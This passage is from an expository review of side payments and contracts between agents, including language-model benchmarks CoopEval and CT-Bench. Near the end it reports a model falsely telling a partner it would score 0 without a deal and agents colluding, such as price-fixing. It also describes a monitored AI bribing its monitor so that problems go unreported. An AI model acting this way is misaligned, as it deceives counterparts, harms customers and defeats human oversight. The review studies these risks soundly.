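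*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which a promised payment hurts its intended recipient. Two drivers approach each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The best outcome is for the first driver to swerve and the second to go straight, which gives them rewards of 1 and 2. If they do the reverse, they get 2 and 0. If both go straight, each loses 10. Before play, the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver will now certainly go straight, because swerving could leave it with −19, so the second has to swerve. The second driver's reward falls from 2 to 0, so it would have voted against the promise if it could.

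Promises of this kind can also undermine cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie analyse two versions of the game, which the table compares with the matrix used here. The same reasoning applies to this matrix.

| Version | Each gets if both cooperate | Lone defector, lone cooperator | Each gets if both defect | Can promises support cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
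| Jackson and Wilkie's first | 2 | 4, −1 | 0 | No |
| Jackson and Wilkie's second | 3 | 4, 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The matrix used here | −1 | 0, −3 | −2 | Yes |

In the first version, a payment of 2 for cooperating would be enough to make both agents cooperate. But if B has promised this payment, A can change its own promise and offer B slightly more than 1 for each act of cooperation by either agent. This makes it expensive for A to cooperate, so B knows that A will defect. B still cooperates, because it loses only 1 by doing so and A pays it more than that. A ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, while welfare falls from 4 to 3. B can gain in the same way, so no pair of promises leads both to cooperate.

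The trick works because A gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator and need only pay B a little over 1 to keep cooperating. In the other two versions, A gains 1 by defecting but would have to pay at least 1, so it would make no net gain. Voluntary promises can therefore solve some Prisoner's Dilemmas but not others.

This is one reason why Jackson and Wilkie's negative result doesn't conflict with the proof, for the matrix used here, that LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. A second is that LIO agents pay only for what others do, whereas A's trick depends on a promise that punishes A for its own cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie note that earlier economists also reached efficient outcomes by restricting players to simpler promises. A third is that the LIO proof leaves out the cost of paying, and its agents follow gradients instead of choosing the promises that suit them best. The proof doesn't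 show that mutual cooperation would survive among agents that could make any promise they liked.

Promises become more useful with three or more players. A player can commit that, if it takes a certain action, it will pay each of the others a large sum, and no single opponent can afford to cancel that commitment by paying it all back. Jackson and Wilkie prove that such promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. Two players can achieve the same by having a third party hold deposits. But every equilibrium of the original game also remains an equilibrium, so mutual defection is still possible.

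Geffner and colleagues restore efficiency for any number of players by letting each player void all promises before play begins. Every welfare-maximising division of rewards that gives everyone more than an equilibrium of the original game then becomes an equilibrium. They consider this veto unrealistic in many settings, because it lets one player cancel another's binding commitment. They propose instead that players make small, capped promises over several rounds and continue only if all agree.

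In one example, two players can stay with an outcome worth 0 to each or move to one worth 10 to the first player and −3 to the second. In each of six rounds, the first player promises to pay the second 1 more if they make the move. The total payment of 6 would make the new outcome worth 4 to the first player and 3 to the second. If either player departs from the plan, the promises stop and both fall back on the outcome worth 0. The cap on each promise is essential, because a single large promise could eliminate the fallback and leave the other player with no way to respond.

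This procedure allows a more even split than the single proposer's contract, but its guarantee is weaker. Geffner and colleagues show that efficient equilibria exist, not that players will reach one, and the players may disagree about which division to aim for. The researchers suggest fixing a default division in advance, such as an equal split of the gain.

Consent also has to cover later promises. Jackson and Wilkie point out that after two players sign a contract, one of them may still gain by adding a promise that undoes part of it. They suggest a clause that rules out any other contract between the same parties. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem doesn't need this clause because their agents vote on a single contract and have no other way to transfer reward. Agents that can also pay each other outside the contract would need the clause and someone able to enforce it.

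## Contracts between language-model agents and the aims of cooperative AI

Formal contracts address the problem of commitment, which is central to cooperative AI. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, define the field as AI research that helps individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They name four capabilities that cooperation often needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions, which range from informal norms to legal systems. Commitment matters when an agent would gain by breaking its word. For example, a driver in heavy traffic might make room for another driver who wants to cross several lanes, but only if that driver will keep moving across instead of staying in front.

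A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does is enough to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. An unconditional promise isn't, because the other player can defect against it. Dafoe and colleagues note that agents usually find it hard to make such conditional commitments on their own, so most conditional commitments in society may need the consent of several parties, as legal contracts do. Besides contracts, they list reputation, delegation to a trusted third party and trusted hardware as ways to make commitments credible. LIO uses none of these, since its agents can stop paying at any time.

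*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats the inability to commit as one cause of costly conflict between AI systems. It recommends developing methods such as gifting and LIO for the most advanced models. At the time, these methods worked only for fairly simple learning agents, and nobody had really adapted them to language models, which is easier to do with contracts.

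### What language models make possible

MOCA agents had to train on each game first and could negotiate only the size of a transfer. A language model can read a game's rules, write its own contract terms, argue for them and vote, without training for that game. Researchers can therefore test whether agents work out for themselves what a contract should reward. They can also compare the results of different mechanisms using the same agents.

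Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *CoopEval*. Their list of six models counts Gemini 3 Flash twice, with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player Public Goods game. In another, the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower number earns more. In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

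The contract version has four steps:

1. Each agent proposes a contract, which sets one number for each action. A positive number is a payment to any player that takes the action, drawn equally from the others. A negative number is a charge that goes to the others.
2. The agents vote for as many proposals as they like. The proposal with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if all sign.
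4. The agents play the game once, and the transfers change their scores.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with several alternatives. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under mediation, a player can delegate its choice of action to a mediator, which chooses based on how many players have delegated. In the table below, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are the study's average payoffs converted to this scale.

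| | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public Goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average after selection | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best overall, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from one game, Public Goods. Without it, the averages would be about 0.78 for contracts and 0.77 for mediation.

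In the Trust game, contracts did worse than both alternatives. A player that keeps the returns can get 20 points instead of 10, so a contract has to shift the payoffs by at least 10 points in favor of sharing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a shift of 1 point is enough. Most models' Trust contracts made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Public Goods, 94% of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. High Trust scores do not necessarily mean that both players cooperated, because total payoff reaches its maximum whenever the first player invests, even if the second keeps everything.

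Less capable models had more trouble with contracts. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, averaged 0.45, while both versions of Gemini scored above 1. Scores above 1 are possible because contracts move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues also tested Stag Hunt, where contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the coordination problem for GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B.

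Signing a contract can also leave a capable model worse off. In Public Goods, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when all defect, though its results varied widely. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when all cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts when its partners defect.

The last row of the table comes from a simulation in which users switched to better-scoring models, which made up a growing share of the population over 1,000 steps. The gaps between repetition, mediation and contracts then almost disappeared. Among the remaining models, repetition works about as well as a contract and needs nobody to enforce it, but the agents have to meet the same partner again. When partners changed every round and agents could see each other's past behaviour, the average before selection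 was only 0.32 at best. Contracts are therefore most useful to agents that deal with strangers.

The simulation only changes the mix of existing models, so it can't show how well contracts would work against agents trained to exploit them. Tewolde and colleagues leave that question open.

### Contracts in code and in conversation

CoopEval's agents act only once after signing. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested agreements that agents have to carry out over many moves. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares, using a chip of the matching colour for each move. Red has plenty of red chips but no blue ones, and Blue has the reverse. A player earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise.

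The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing holds them to it, and they left 32% of these promises unfulfilled. Before play, they can also negotiate a binding contract in one of three forms:

- **Coded tile contract:** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A separate language model, the judge, turns their agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and software makes the payments.
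- **Natural-language tile contract:** The players have the same negotiation but draw up no list. The judge rereads the conversation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- **Points contract:** A player promises to give the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal, and software makes the transfer.

Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the others played each board once. On the 20 boards where each player needed the other's help, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded tile contract and 46% with a natural-language contract.

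Players did worse with natural-language contracts than with no contract, although the terms were about as generous as those of coded contracts. Both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players together needed help with four, so they still had to make further deals. They made 0.7 of these per game under natural-language contracts, compared with 1.4 under coded ones. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement.

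However, the comparison changes two things at once. Only the coded version gave players a summary to confirm, which may have helped them notice what they had left out. A natural-language contract with a confirmed summary might do better.

Contracts helped most when players had to rely on promises. Across all 80 boards, coded tile contracts raised the share of games in which both players finished from 60% to 79%. In a version where players swapped chips on the spot, the share rose only from 65% to 71%.

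The partner's reliability mattered too. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on boards where both players needed help. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, while Qwen-3-30B broke nearly all of its promises.

| GPT-4.1's partner | Who moved first | GPT-4.1's score without a contract | With a coded tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 54.0 |
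| Qwen-3-30B | Qwen-3-30B | 3.2 | 48.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 69.5 | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.5 | 59.0 |

The contract rescued GPT-4.1 from an unreliable partner but cost it about 10 points with a reliable one.

On the 40 unequal boards, Red could finish alone and Blue could not. Coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Red could have gained too, because paying for one of Blue's moves takes 5 points from Red and reaching the goal is worth around 70 to Blue, so Blue could pay Red enough to benefit both. Both players scored higher than they could have with no interaction on only 6% of these boards with a contract, and on none without one.

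Points contracts make such a payment possible. In one game, two copies of GPT-4.1 agreed that Blue would give Red 18 points on reaching the goal and get nothing in return. Blue would still keep around 50 points instead of getting 0. Players signed points contracts 92% of the time, but both finished in only 62% of games, barely more than without a contract. The contracts gave players an incentive to help but didn't bind them to, and the models often failed to act on that incentive.

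Models newer than those in either study now exist. The more capable models generally handled contracts better, so newer ones may write and follow contracts more reliably. They may also be better at finding terms that favour themselves.

### Enforcement

Both benchmarks make enforcement easy because their software sees every move and controls all the points. Outside a simulation, someone has to observe what the agents do, interpret the terms and make the payments. Hammond and colleagues say that building practical infrastructure for trust and transparency between agents is an open problem. They also describe the law on AI agents' contractual obligations as underdeveloped, so a designer should name the person or company responsible for each agent.

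Contract terms should depend on events that the enforcer can verify. It is easy to check whether an agent delivered a file on time, but much harder to check whether it did its best. Better records can make more terms possible. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors, which could serve as evidence after an accident.

Terms in ordinary language also need an interpreter. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves their judge had approved and found only three errors, all involving a square next to one in the contract. This is encouraging, but checking approved moves can't show how often the judge refused a payment that the contract required. The judge also relies on the players' conversation, and a player could word its messages to mislead the judge, so a test for practical use should include players that try to do this.

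An agent may still be unable to pay what it owes. In CT-Bench, a player immediately scores 0 if it has promised a chip it no longer has. This discourages reckless promises but does not compensate the partner, which may have planned its route around the payment. Points contracts avoid the problem because a player owes points only after reaching the goal, and reaching the goal earns it at least as many points as it can owe. Where payment can't wait for such a gain, the enforcer could hold a deposit from the start.

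### Collusion, pressure and unequal terms

Agents that sign a contract may benefit at the expense of others. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. The classic case is firms agreeing to keep prices high, and CoopEval contains a version of it. Tewolde and colleagues explain their Traveller's Dilemma as a game between two sellers who set prices, where full cooperation means that both charge the maximum. Contracts raised the score in this game from 0.06 to 0.71. If the game included customers, the same agreement would be price-fixing. The models saw only an abstract game about numbers, so this doesn't show that they would knowingly form a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

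Collusion could also undermine AI safety methods that use one system to check another. A payment from the monitored system could give the monitor a reason not to report problems. An enforcer can refuse to carry out a contract for such a payment, but this helps only if the enforcer sees the terms and the agents have no other way to pay each other.

The right to refuse a contract offers little protection to an agent with a poor alternative, so a proposer may gain by threatening to make that alternative worse. Dafoe and colleagues point out that conditional commitments can support threats as well as promises. Agents may also mislead each other about their alternatives. In one CT-Bench negotiation, Claude Haiku 4.5 told its partner that it would score 0 without a deal, although both agents could finish alone on that board.

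More information can make the terms less equal. On unequal boards, Red negotiated a net 12.9 points from Blue when the copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's position and chips, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

A designer can limit unequal terms by restricting the form of the contract. CoopEval's contracts set the same payment for an action whoever takes it, so if everyone cooperates, the transfers cancel out and the proposer can't collect a signing fee. But this form also rules out compensation for an agent that gives up more reward than the others to cooperate, such as the cleaner in Cleanup.

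Payments without contracts also carry risks. Yang and colleagues warned that agents could use learned incentives to exploit others, and the underpaid lever-puller in Escape Room is an example. A contract at least sets the payment before the agent does the work.

### Selfish agents and prosocial ones

Developers could instead train models to care about others, which would reduce the need for payments. Tewolde and colleagues argue that this approach is fragile because it depends on developers and users choosing it, while competition favours those who don't. In their tests, GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without a mechanism. It averaged −0.13, worse than if everyone had defected, and selection drove out such cooperative models. With contracts, mediation or repetition, selection favoured cooperation, and the models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices.

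Wyse and colleagues add that an agent acting for someone has to put that person's interests first. A user who gives an agent access to a bank account would not want it to accept a bad deal just because the other side asked politely.

Even so, their results suggest that good dispositions have practical value. On boards where both players needed help, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 70 points each without a contract, the best possible joint result, and 65 with a coded tile contract. Agents that keep their word can cooperate without negotiating and enforcing a contract. Hammond and colleagues suggest that developers who can't change an agent's goals may still be able to train it to be less vengeful or less inclined to treat every interaction as a contest.

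Agents' dispositions matter even more to people outside the contract. A mechanism that makes cooperation profitable for two selling agents gives them no reason to consider their customers. Customers have to be protected by limits on which contracts an enforcer may carry out, or by agents that would refuse to sign contracts that would harm them.
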